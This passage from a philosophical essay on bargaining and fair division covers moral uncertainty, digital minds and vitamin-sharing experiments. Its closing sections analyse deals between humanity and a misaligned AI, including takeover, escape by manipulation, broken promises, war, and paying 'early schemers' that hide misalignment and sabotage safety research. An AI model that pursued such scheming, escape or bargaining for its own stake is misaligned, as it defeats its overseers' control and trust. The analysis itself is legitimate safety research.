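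Their other main objection is about how to divide up decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the value of each combination on total utilitarianism, then on common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
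|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both theories. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of zero on both theories instead of nine. Nobody can plan every decision of their life at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how choices are grouped as a serious problem. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a related objection to several methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation. These methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory than the opposite choices.

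In their 2019 manuscript, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, although they thought bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism might count in its favour. In the version published in 2024, they judged bargaining more favourably, as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### A market instead of a parliament

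*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts from the idea that a donor with 60 per cent credence in one theory should normally spend 60 per cent of the money as that theory recommends. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, appears to do something similar when it divides money between "worldviews". Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to a proportional split. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence that deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent credence in the reverse. Moving money from soup kitchens to deworming then always raises the expected value, so deworming gets everything.

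Kaczmarek and colleagues instead imagine a market in which each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is what happens if each representative spends their share as they wish. They trade only if all of them benefit, and the Nash solution selects the trade. The solution needs no extra weights because the shares already reflect the credences. When no trade would help, as with deworming and soup kitchens, the donor splits the money.

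In one example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half of her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and the result scores zero on both theories. Spending it all on mosquito nets would score 3 on both, while spending it all on one theory's top-ranked cause would score 10 on that theory. Representatives bargaining for the two theories both do better with nets than with the even split, so they agree that Jane should give everything to malaria prevention.

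Maya's projects also allow a trade if she can partly fund them and their benefits grow in proportion to spending. Without a deal, if the insect theory's representative spent its share on the reserve, the money would save an average of 9.1 people and 3.5 million insects. The Nash solution moves the reserve's money and some of the hospital's to farming, so the hospital gets about 42 per cent and farming 58 per cent. This saves 10.5 people and 5.8 million insects.

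Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that their approach avoids comparisons between theories, resists fanaticism and makes morality less demanding. In one example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car but could donate the money and save a child's life. He mostly believes donating would be generous but optional, though he has some credence in a theory that requires it. Donating is permissible on both theories and keeping the money may be gravely wrong, so he seems obliged to donate even if his credence in the stricter theory is low. In the market, the representative of common-sense morality doesn't mind how its share is spent. George is therefore permitted to donate everything or only the share that matches his credence in the stricter theory.

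The market works less well for decisions that can't be divided. Suppose pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save two strangers, and the decision-maker has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires it and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. If the representatives get lottery tickets instead of money, there is a one-in-ten chance that the decision-maker pushes him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether this is acceptable. They also offer a version in which the decision-maker takes the action with the highest chance, but they don't choose between the two versions.

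Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of dividing up decisions by saying that people should consider everything they are able to decide now together. Jenny can settle both of her choices at once, so she should let two die and reduce extinction risk. This answer seems right for Jenny, but it would not help if she learned about the donation only after making the other choice. They acknowledge that they have not fully worked out what it means to be able to decide something.

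### Where should the theories start from?

The choice of disagreement point can decide the result even when the options and credences stay the same. For example, suffering everywhere might matter under one worldview, while only people nearby matter under another. Relative to the status quo, option A is worth 2 under the first and 10 under the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. If the two worldviews have equal weight, the Nash solution is B.

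| Gains measured from | Option A | Product | Option B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2, 10 | 20 | 4, 6 | 24 |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 |

The worst possible outcome is 10,000 points below the status quo on the first worldview but only two points below it on the second. If that outcome is the baseline, the Nash solution favours A. Switching from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain measured from the status quo, but increases its gain measured from the worst outcome by only 0.02 per cent. The first worldview, which counts more suffering, loses influence because it rates the worst outcome as so much worse.

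Maya's bargain is just as sensitive to the disagreement point under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method. The hospital had a 65 per cent chance when the disagreement point was the worst results on the frontier, but its chance falls to 18 per cent if disagreement means that she funds nothing. If disagreement instead meant a disaster that killed 1,000 people and no insects, the Nash solution would give the hospital no chance, even if Maya had 99 per cent credence in the human theory. Each percentage point added to the hospital's chance would reduce the gain on the insect theory by a fraction about 170 times as large as the fraction it added to the gain on the human theory, and credences of 99 to 1 are not enough to offset that. Bargaining can therefore be fanatical too, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise.

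In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point can be a matter of fact because the talks may really fail. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact about them, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out. They therefore look for a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. This is a reasonable way to refine a method, but the results then can't also be independent evidence for the disagreement point.

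Each theory's worst result among all the proposals is easier to rule out as a disagreement point, because a hopeless proposal can then change the decision. In another of their examples, a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter is choosing between cash for poor families, leaflets promoting veganism and eradicating a disease that affects both people and animals. If both views get equal credence and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result on the frontier, the Nash solution is to fund disease eradication. Suppose someone then proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which would be terrible if animals matter and useless if they don't. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst result among all the proposals, this addition switches the grant to cash for poor families. Taking the worst results only from the frontier prevents this, but that advantage doesn't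 establish that bargaining between the theories should start there.

The status quo gives an advantage to any theory on which things are already going well. A future without people isn't neutral either, because anti-natalists would be content with it and have little reason to compromise. Dividing the money by credence has a better rationale, because it gives each theory a share of the donor's resources regardless of how much is at stake on it. But Kaczmarek and colleagues borrow this starting point from markets with established property rights, and it isn't obvious that a theory can own anything. Dividing by credence also leaves less room for compromise. If each theory has a cause that suits it much better than any shared one, every representative will prefer to keep its own share, and the money will be split in proportion to credence without any bargaining.

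## Beings that turn resources into welfare more cheaply than humans

Unlike a moral theory, a being with feelings can be worse off when a bargain goes against it. If such a being got far more welfare than a human from the same resources, it might also have a far stronger claim to them. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this possibility as an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, which gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising total utility then seems to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

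Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine such a creature, because its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as that of the luckiest person we know. He thought this cast doubt on the example's force. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, answers that a moral theory must also cover beings that are merely possible, and that people may one day be able to build this one. Parfit himself pointed out that a large enough population of ordinary lives could also outweigh everyone now alive, and such a population is easy to imagine.

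Nozick's solution was a moral constraint against sacrificing some people for others. Barta objects that refusing every sacrifice would be monstrous, for instance letting a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. Nozick could reply that his constraint doesn't stop anyone from wading in. But the constraint doesn't help us divide resources that nobody owns yet, because giving the monster more of them takes nothing from anyone.

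### Nine ways to be efficient

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious minds running on computers could fit Nozick's description of a utility monster. They find the word "monster" offensive, so they use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe nine ways digital minds could become this efficient.

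Software is quick to copy, so a few digital minds could soon become a vast population. Each would also take few resources to sustain. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

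Designed minds could also get more welfare from the same resources by having different feelings from humans. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasure, which evolved to promote reproduction rather than happiness. A designer could remove these limits, and might also make pleasures more intense than any a human can feel. Evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. A designed mind wouldn't need to have this imbalance.

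The remaining ways depend more on what wellbeing is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, a digital mind could have preferences that are trivial to satisfy, or perhaps superhumanly strong ones. If it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, a digital mind could have more of them. The most efficient size for a mind may also differ from ours, since a match would be a coincidence. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

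*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this list mixes up one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. Copying a mind doesn't make any individual better at using resources. Shulman and Bostrom mention both possibilities in their abstract, but their definition of a super-beneficiary covers only the single being.

A large population of digital minds would cause problems even for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans. If their population grew fast enough, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it paid for the most life, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans and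 change the payment system.

### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. They suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds could make total resources astronomically large. Both sides would therefore do much better with C than with an even chance of A or B.

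The 90 per cent figure depends on how quickly additional resources lose value for humans. Suppose every tenfold increase over humanity's present resources is worth the same. If the total grew a trillionfold, humans would get 12 tenfold increases under A and eight under C, so C would be 67 per cent as good for them as A. For C to be 90 per cent as good, the total would have to grow by a factor of 10^40. If human value has an upper limit, a much smaller expansion could be enough. But if human value is linear in resources, C gives humans only 0.01 per cent of what they want.

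The agreement may be harder to keep than to reach, because once super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would want to give them the humans' share as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This may seem manipulative, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's wishes in such detail. They reply that a digital mind has no natural default preferences, so programmers may have to choose some anyway. They also compare limits on copying digital minds to the limits on reproduction that humans would probably accept if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

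One could also avoid the conflict by never creating super-beneficiaries. This option appeals to people who think morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating happy people. But a strict form of that view implies that nobody has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. A policy of not creating super-beneficiaries also gives no guidance once they exist.

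### Five principles and 1,001 units of energy

Suppose a human and a digital being have to share 1,001 units of energy. The human gets one unit of welfare from each unit of energy, the digital being gets 1,000, and neither has diminishing returns. The table shows what several principles of fair division would give them.

| Principle | Energy for the human | Energy for the being | Human's welfare | Being's welfare |
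|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | 0 | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Equal welfare | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mild priority to the worse off | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Strong priority to the worse off | 970 | 31 | 970 | 30,700 |
| Equal resources | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500,500 |
| Absence of envy | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500,500 |

Equal welfare sends nearly all the energy to the human, because the human needs 1,000 units to be as well off as the being is with one. The egalitarian solution also gives more to the less efficient side. If the being became twice as efficient, its share would fall to about half a unit, but both sides' welfare would rise from 1,000 to about 1,000.5. At the original efficiency, total welfare is 2,000, only 0.2 per cent of what the same energy could produce. This is a large loss for the sake of equality if the welfare of both counts in the same way.

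Priority to the worse off means that an extra unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. It can favour either side, depending on how strong the priority is. In the mild version, the weight of extra welfare is inversely proportional to the square root of the welfare someone already has. At the division in the table, the being has a million times as much welfare as the human, so its extra welfare counts for a thousandth as much. But it gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of energy, so moving energy either way would bring no improvement. If the weight is inversely proportional to existing welfare itself, the two sides get equal amounts of energy. In the strong version, the weight is inversely proportional to the square of existing welfare, and most of the energy goes to the human.

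A division is free of envy if neither side would rather have the other's share. When there is only one resource and both want more of it, only equal shares pass this test. With several goods, an envy-free division can be unequal, because two people with different tastes may each be happy with a different bundle. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007) discusses both comparisons with equal division and the absence of envy as criteria for an equitable allocation.

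If 1,000 digital minds, each exactly as efficient as a human, replaced the single being, equal welfare and equal resources would both give one unit of energy to each mind and one to the human. The human's share under equal welfare would therefore fall from 1,000 units to one. Maximising the sum would no longer favour either side, because a unit of energy would produce the same welfare wherever it went. The objection to Shulman and Bostrom's list therefore matters a great deal, because a single efficient being would reduce the human's share under the greatest-sum principle, whereas many ordinary ones would reduce it under principles of equality.

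The principles also require different information about welfare. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether one person is better off than another, from comparisons of units, such as whether one person would gain more than another. Maximising a sum requires comparisons of units, equalising welfare requires comparisons of levels, and most forms of priority to the worse off require both.

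Equal resources and the absence of envy require neither a zero point for welfare nor a comparison of welfare between the two sides, since each side judges both shares by its own preferences. A rule that weights each gain in inverse proportion to the recipient's welfare comes close to this. It needs a zero point for each side, but it doesn't depend on the being's efficiency. If the being is 1,000 times as efficient as a human, its gains are 1,000 times as large but each unit of gain gets a thousandth of the weight, so the two effects cancel. If the zero point is what each side gets without a deal, this rule gives the Nash bargaining solution.

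### Grapefruit, avocados and vitamin F

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to choose between some of these principles in a simpler case. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered the question at the end of their entrance examination. In the question, Jones and Smith must divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and each cares only about getting as much vitamin F as possible. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. They can't trade afterwards.

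Jones has no use for avocados, so it makes sense to give them all to Smith and decide only how to divide the grapefruit. If Jones gets eight grapefruit and Smith gets four, each receives 800 milligrams. If Jones gets all 12, the total rises from 1,600 to 1,800 milligrams, but Jones receives 1,200 and Smith only 600.

In other versions, Smith's body got only 20 or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also wrote versions about tastes instead of needs. In these, Jones detested avocados and would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit, while Smith would pay up to 50 or 20 cents a pound, depending on the version, for either fruit. Both were in the same income-tax bracket. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. A dash means the division was not on the list of answers.

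| Version | Respondents | Half of each fruit to both | Jones gets 2 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit | 8 grapefruit | 9 grapefruit | 12 grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, Smith gets 50 mg | 163 | 8 | – | – | 0 | 82 | 8 | 2 |
| Need, Smith gets 20 mg | 146 | 4 | – | 82 | 4 | 7 | – | 3 |
| Need, Smith gets 9.1 mg | 52 | 17 | 38 | – | 27 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Taste, Smith pays 50 cents | 122 | 9 | – | – | 4 | 28 | 24 | 35 |
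| Taste, Smith pays 20 cents | 102 | 12 | – | 6 | 7 | 28 | – | 47 |

When the fruit met a need, most respondents equalised the vitamins in the first version, and they were willing to compensate Smith for a worse metabolism. When Smith's yield fell from 50 to 20 milligrams in the second version, the most popular division cut Jones's share from eight grapefruit to four. If the starting point is no fruit for anyone, the Nash solution gives Jones 12 grapefruit and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him eight. Both solutions are scale-invariant, so Smith's yield doesn't affect these results. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore matched 82 per cent of answers in the first version but only 7 per cent in the second.

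The most popular answer in the second version also fails the envy test, because Jones would get four grapefruit and would prefer Smith's share, which contains eight. In the first version, Jones would get eight grapefruit and Smith four, so Jones would not envy Smith. Most respondents therefore seem to have cared more about equal vitamins than about avoiding envy.

This support weakened when Smith became very inefficient. When he got 9.1 milligrams from each grapefruit, only 38 per cent chose to equalise the vitamins by leaving Jones with two grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected respondents to abandon equality altogether if the yield fell further. They didn't test a ratio as extreme as 1,000 to one, at which equalising would leave Jones with about a fortieth of one grapefruit and give each of them only 2.4 milligrams. Someone who accepts equal welfare in the first version could reasonably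 reject it at this ratio, and for the same reason refuse to give 1,000 of the 1,001 units of energy to the human.

Respondents were much less willing to compensate Smith for weak tastes than for a poor metabolism. When the amount Smith would pay fell from 50 cents to 20, the share who equalised willingness to pay fell from 28 to 6 per cent, and the share who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 per cent. But the share who gave Jones at least eight grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 per cent, so respondents didn't clearly penalise Smith either.

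If a digital being needs energy to survive and a human wants it for a bigger house, these answers suggest treating the two claims differently even when the welfare figures are the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that the line between needs and tastes isn't always clear. A sculptor who requires expensive materials might have a need, a taste or a productive occupation.

Another version suggests that people consider the goods as well as the welfare. Jones now needed half a milligram of vitamin G, from avocados, with each milligram of vitamin F, from grapefruit. Smith needed only vitamin G. The set of possible benefits was the same as in the first version, so any rule based only on utilities would select the same pair of benefits in both. But the share of respondents who equalised the benefits fell from 82 to 37 per cent, and the share who maximised the total rose from 2 to 38 per cent.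 This may be because the division with the largest total now split the avocados equally and gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith didn't want. The answer options also differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents might have divided real fruit differently. Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that considered judgements are better evidence about justice than behaviour. Groups of economists gave almost identical answers to the first version, so the results don't seem to depend on the examination setting.

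People may also be too ready to treat numbers as comparable. When Jones and Smith merely held different beliefs about how much vitamin F the fruits contained, 51 per cent of 145 respondents still gave Jones eight grapefruit. Each man would then believe he had received 800 milligrams, but their beliefs about the fruits can't both be true. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students made the same choice, although they had several weeks to think about it.

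### Can satisfied preferences be compared?

Jones and Smith could be compared in milligrams, but there may be no common measure for a human and a digital mind. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman examined the view that someone's welfare is the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. Grilo (2026), a post with the same title, includes an AI-written summary that Hausman considered accurate. The argument runs roughly as follows.

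1. A ranking shows only which outcomes someone prefers. One might try to compare two people by counting the alternatives above and below each person's position. But there are infinitely many once lotteries are included, and the way one counts them is arbitrary.

2. Choices among gambles make it possible to measure distances within one person's ranking. If the ranking has no top or bottom, however, every position still has an infinite distance above and below it, so the distances don't help.

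3. If the ranking has a top and a bottom, the only correct method is to score the bottom as 0 and the top as 1 for everyone. Nobody can be lower than a person whose preferences aren't satisfied at all.

4. This method gives implausible results. For example, someone who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than someone in the same circumstances who can't.

Hausman concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. His scale resembles zero-to-one normalisation, but it covers everything a person has conceived of instead of only the available options. He doesn't defend it as fair. It would make Nozick's monster impossible, because nobody's satisfaction could exceed 1. In the steel example, the paperclip side has no best outcome, since it would always prefer more paperclips. Hausman's argument therefore implies that there is no fact about whether 50 million paperclips satisfy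 it more than 50 rescues satisfy the lives side.

In a 1996 critical note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argued that his arguments for the third step fail. She added that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible theories. Her reply defends the preference view against Hausman, but it doesn't supply another way to make the comparisons.

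In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) start from the conviction that some comparisons of well-being between people are plainly true. For example, if Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net, he loses far less than the child who gets the net can expect to gain. The paper examines an attempt to explain such facts using preferences about being different people. Someone might prefer being Makena and eating meat, with her tastes, to being Laurence and eating fish, with his. Such preferences would put both lives on one scale.

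Greaves and Lederman think people can have such preferences, but doubt that these preferences solve the problem. Depending on how one develops the theory, it conflicts with what people prefer for their own lives, leaves many comparisons undecided, or has other unattractive commitments. Comparing people's welfare is easier if welfare is pleasure, because we can then compare people by the similarity of their brain states.

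List offers a more hopeful answer for welfare understood as experience. Behaviour doesn't settle how one person's feelings compare with another's, just as it may not settle which of two translations of a foreign language is right. People can still translate because they rely on established conventions, and they could likewise agree to treat certain observable signs as measures of welfare. This seems reasonable between humans, who have similar bodies. It is riskier for digital minds, because a designer could give them the outward signs of joy without the feeling. Barta suggests that an artificial agent's mind might be open to inspection, but observers would still have to decide how to convert what they saw into amounts of human happiness.

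If nobody can make that comparison, the figure of 1,000 in the energy example has no basis. The greatest-sum and equal-welfare principles then cannot be used to divide resources, but the equal-resources and no-envy principles still can.

### Preferences without welfare

Shulman and Bostrom point out that an agent can have preferences without being conscious, if "preferences" just means whatever best explains its goal-directed behaviour. Whether a paperclip maker with no feelings has welfare depends on the theory of welfare. It has none if only experiences matter, but it benefits from each paperclip if satisfied preferences are enough. Some versions of the preference view exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on a university's lawns, and might exclude a wish for endless paperclips too.

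If the paperclip maker has no welfare, maximising total welfare gives all the steel to the life-saving side and saves 100 people. Strict equality of welfare would mean letting all 100 die, because the paperclip maker's welfare is zero whatever happens. Defenders of equality can avoid this by applying it only to beings that can be better or worse off. Dividing resources equally, or so that no agent envies another's share, would still give each side 50 tonnes if the rule applied to every agent with preferences. But if an agent could never be harmed by getting less, it is hard to see why its preference for someone else's share would matter.

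An agent whose preferences are easy to satisfy would cause less trouble. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button. Satisfying it completely would take almost no resources, and it would have no claim to anything more. Such minds would threaten humans only if there were also a reason to create as many of them as possible.

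Someone who denies that the paperclip maker has welfare might still give it steel because the side that values lives needs its consent. Shulman and Bostrom consider a contractarian approach like this, which weights each agent's preferences by its bargaining position. They worry that it comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to people who want to help those too weak to bargain. This approach would give a share of the steel to a paperclip maker that felt nothing but controlled access to the steel, and none to a digital mind that could suffer but had nothing to offer.

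## Humanity and a misaligned AI

Humans could also be the weaker side in a bargain. Suppose a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, became far more capable than humanity and wanted only paperclips. Some people hope it would still leave humanity a few stars because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, and a star system holds only about one part in 10^24 of the resources within reach. Others base their hope on logical decision theory, in which agents consider how other agents' predictions depend on their own decisions. Such agents can cooperate without enforcement, so a superintelligent one might cooperate with humans.

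Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that decision theory alone gives a misaligned AI no reason to leave humans a share. An AI that values paperclips would cooperate only when that gets it more paperclips, and leaving humans even one star system would mean making far fewer. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the AI would defect, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's. To get a share, humans must be able to add something to what the AI could get alone, or withhold something from it.

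The AI would also give up resources by leaving Earth alone. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy. Burning the biosphere for fuel might speed up the AI's expansion enough for it to reach more galaxies before they moved out of range.

Humans and a misaligned AI might have very little to bargain over. In an invented example, the AI would get 99.999 of 100 units of resources alone, or all 100 with human help, and humans would get nothing without a deal. Cooperation would therefore add only 0.001 units to divide. If value is linear in resources, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give humans 0.0005 units. No rule can give them more than 0.001 without leaving the AI worse off than it would be alone.

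But if the 100 units are everything within reach, 0.0005 units would be about five quintillion star systems. Humans who value each additional star system much less than the last could be very happy with that. If humans can contribute nothing, there is nothing to divide, so the hope depends more on whether they can contribute even a hundred-thousandth of the total than on how little the AI would lose by giving up a few stars.

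### Releasing the AI in exchange for half the universe

Humans might have something to bargain with if they could refuse to release the AI. Soares expects a superintelligence to manipulate or hack its way out, but argues that a deal would probably fail even if it couldn't. Suppose its developers demand half the universe in return for releasing it. They inspect the AI and think there is a 50 per cent chance that it would keep the deal. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than what they would get from the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same and would break the deal. The AI would therefore gain nothing by giving up half the universe.

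The AI has a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if the developers' decision depends on whether this particular AI would do so. The developers would have to predict how it would choose in the distant future, when it would be far more intelligent. The AI might also contain a hidden part that humans would overlook but another superintelligence would recognise. It could then keep its promises only to partners that understood it.

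*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. The car is worth buying only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. But a dishonest seller who realises that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will offer the broken ones.

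The essay contrasts this with FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each can analyse the other's code. Humans can't analyse an AI this well. A young AI might also make a sincere promise that its more intelligent successor sees no reason to keep, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four.

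Soares adds that people who could verify such a promise wouldn't need to offer half the universe. They could keep the AI switched off unless it designed another AI that would verifiably use 99.9 per cent of the universe for human values and 0.1 per cent for paperclips. If it refused, they could try a different AI. A commenter on the essay replied that all the AIs they might build could follow a policy of refusing less than half, and each would then get 500 times as much if the humans gave in. Even perfect verification wouldn't settle the split, because each side could still try to hold out for more.

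The same commenter described how competition between developers could weaken the human position. In the example, one company has an AI that wants paperclips, and a rival will soon release one that wants staples. If humans demand half the universe, the paperclip AI can do better by refusing and letting the staple AI take over, provided that the staple AI then turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips. The staple AI would keep a quarter instead of getting nothing. The two AIs would have to agree to this without communicating, by predicting each other's behaviour.

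### A millionth or a trillionth

Another commenter agreed that decision theory wouldn't get humanity half the universe, but thought that Soares hadn't ruled out a much smaller share. A misaligned AI might use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. The commenter warned that such an AI could still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict with humanity.

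An AI might give the humans something small in case their decision really had depended on its promise. Soares replies that giving them a star system would make sense only if the chance of this was above about one in 10^24. He thinks a superintelligence that studied its makers could become confident that the chance was lower. That would take evidence about as strong as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row.

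Humans elsewhere could also reward the AI for sparing people. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, and humans may build a safe AI in some of them. These humans could make paperclips in their own branch for AIs that spare people in others. Soares doubted that this trade would be worthwhile, because the surviving humans could use the same resources for themselves. They would also have to guess which goals to serve, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks.

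As with Treutlein's Alice and Bob, much depends on how quickly additional resources lose value. One commenter would rather have a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including their loved ones, than a 1 per cent chance of any outcome, however good, and a 99 per cent chance of extinction. People with such preferences would lose little by giving up distant stars. Soares accepted that the surviving branches might secure an asteroid for humans in many places, but thought even this looked "pretty dicey".

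### When either side could win

Humans have more to bargain with if the AI might lose a conflict. Suppose a war would give all 100 units of resources to the AI with a probability of 0.3, and to humans otherwise. The AI's value is linear in resources, and human value grows as the square root of resources.

1. The AI can expect 30 units from war, so humans can get at most 70 from a deal.

2. Humans value 100 units at 10, so a 70 per cent chance of getting them is worth 7. A guaranteed 49 units is also worth 7. Any deal that gives humans between 49 and 70 units is therefore better than war for both sides.

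3. If humans get h units, the product of the gains is (√h − 7)(70 − h). With s = √h, this becomes (s − 7)(70 − s²), which is largest when 3s² − 14s − 70 = 0. So s is about 7.70, and the Nash solution gives humans about 59.3 units and the AI 40.7.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives almost the same result. The table shows how the deal changes as the AI grows stronger.

| AI's chance of winning | Units for humans that both sides prefer to war | Units for humans in the Nash solution |
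|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49 to 70 | 59.3 |
| 50% | 25 to 50 | 36.9 |
| 90% | 1 to 10 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 99.999% | 0.00000001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the AI can expect 99.999 units without a deal, as in the earlier illustration. Humans' share can never exceed their chance of winning, however much they need it. Rawls would object that this rewards a threat advantage.

If humans valued resources linearly too, a deal could be better than war for both sides only if the war itself did damage. If war destroyed 20 of the 100 units of resources, humans could expect 56 units from fighting and the AI 24. A deal that split the 20 saved units equally would give humans 66 and the AI 34.

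These deals also depend on nobody knowing who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some long-lasting agreements benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty, even though it often seems wise to delay such agreements until people know more about the future.

Two sides might fight even when a deal would benefit both. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational opponents may fight because they hide their strength, can't divide what they are fighting over, or can't commit to an agreement. For example, an AI with 40.7 units could use them to grow stronger and then demand the rest.

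### Paying an early AI

Most proposals for deals concern AIs that are too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) focuses on AIs that hide their misalignment and have at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable AIs to replace it, and their goals may differ from its own. It could help humans by revealing its misalignment, reporting security flaws and no longer sabotaging safety research. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation that served the AI's interests. The AI might spend the money on a cause it cared about or on computing power to reflect on its values.

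Redwood Research doesn't suggest a fixed share. The largest share humans should give the AI depends on how much it can reduce the danger from later AIs, and on whether humans could make a deal with another AI instead. Suppose humans have a 50 per cent chance of controlling the future, the early AI has a 1 per cent chance, and later AIs with other goals have the rest. Suppose also that humans' chance rises to 80 per cent if the early AI gives up its attempt to take control and helps them.

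If both sides value shares of the future linearly, the AI would need at least 1.25 per cent of the future in the cases where humans win, and humans could give it up to 37.5 per cent without being worse off than with no deal. The Nash bargaining solution would give the AI about 19 per cent. If the AI thought humans had only an even chance of handing over its share, its minimum would double to 2.5 per cent. If several AIs could provide the same help, competition could push the share towards the minimum.

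The early AI might prefer to help a later AI and hope for a reward, as in the example with paperclips and staples. Redwood Research thinks humans have a big advantage over a later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly. Developers could also vary how they train each generation, so that a later AI would be less likely to share the early one's goals.

Finnveden (2025), in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, examines how much humans would need to offer AIs to prevent a takeover attempt, which depends on what the AIs want. If the AIs all share one goal and value resources linearly, the offer must be large. Humans might offer half of all future resources, but perhaps there is only a 50 per cent chance that they would keep their promise, and the AIs might halve that chance again because they distrust the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5 per cent of the resources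 to the AIs, enough to deter them from a takeover attempt that had about a 10 per cent chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about offering so much.

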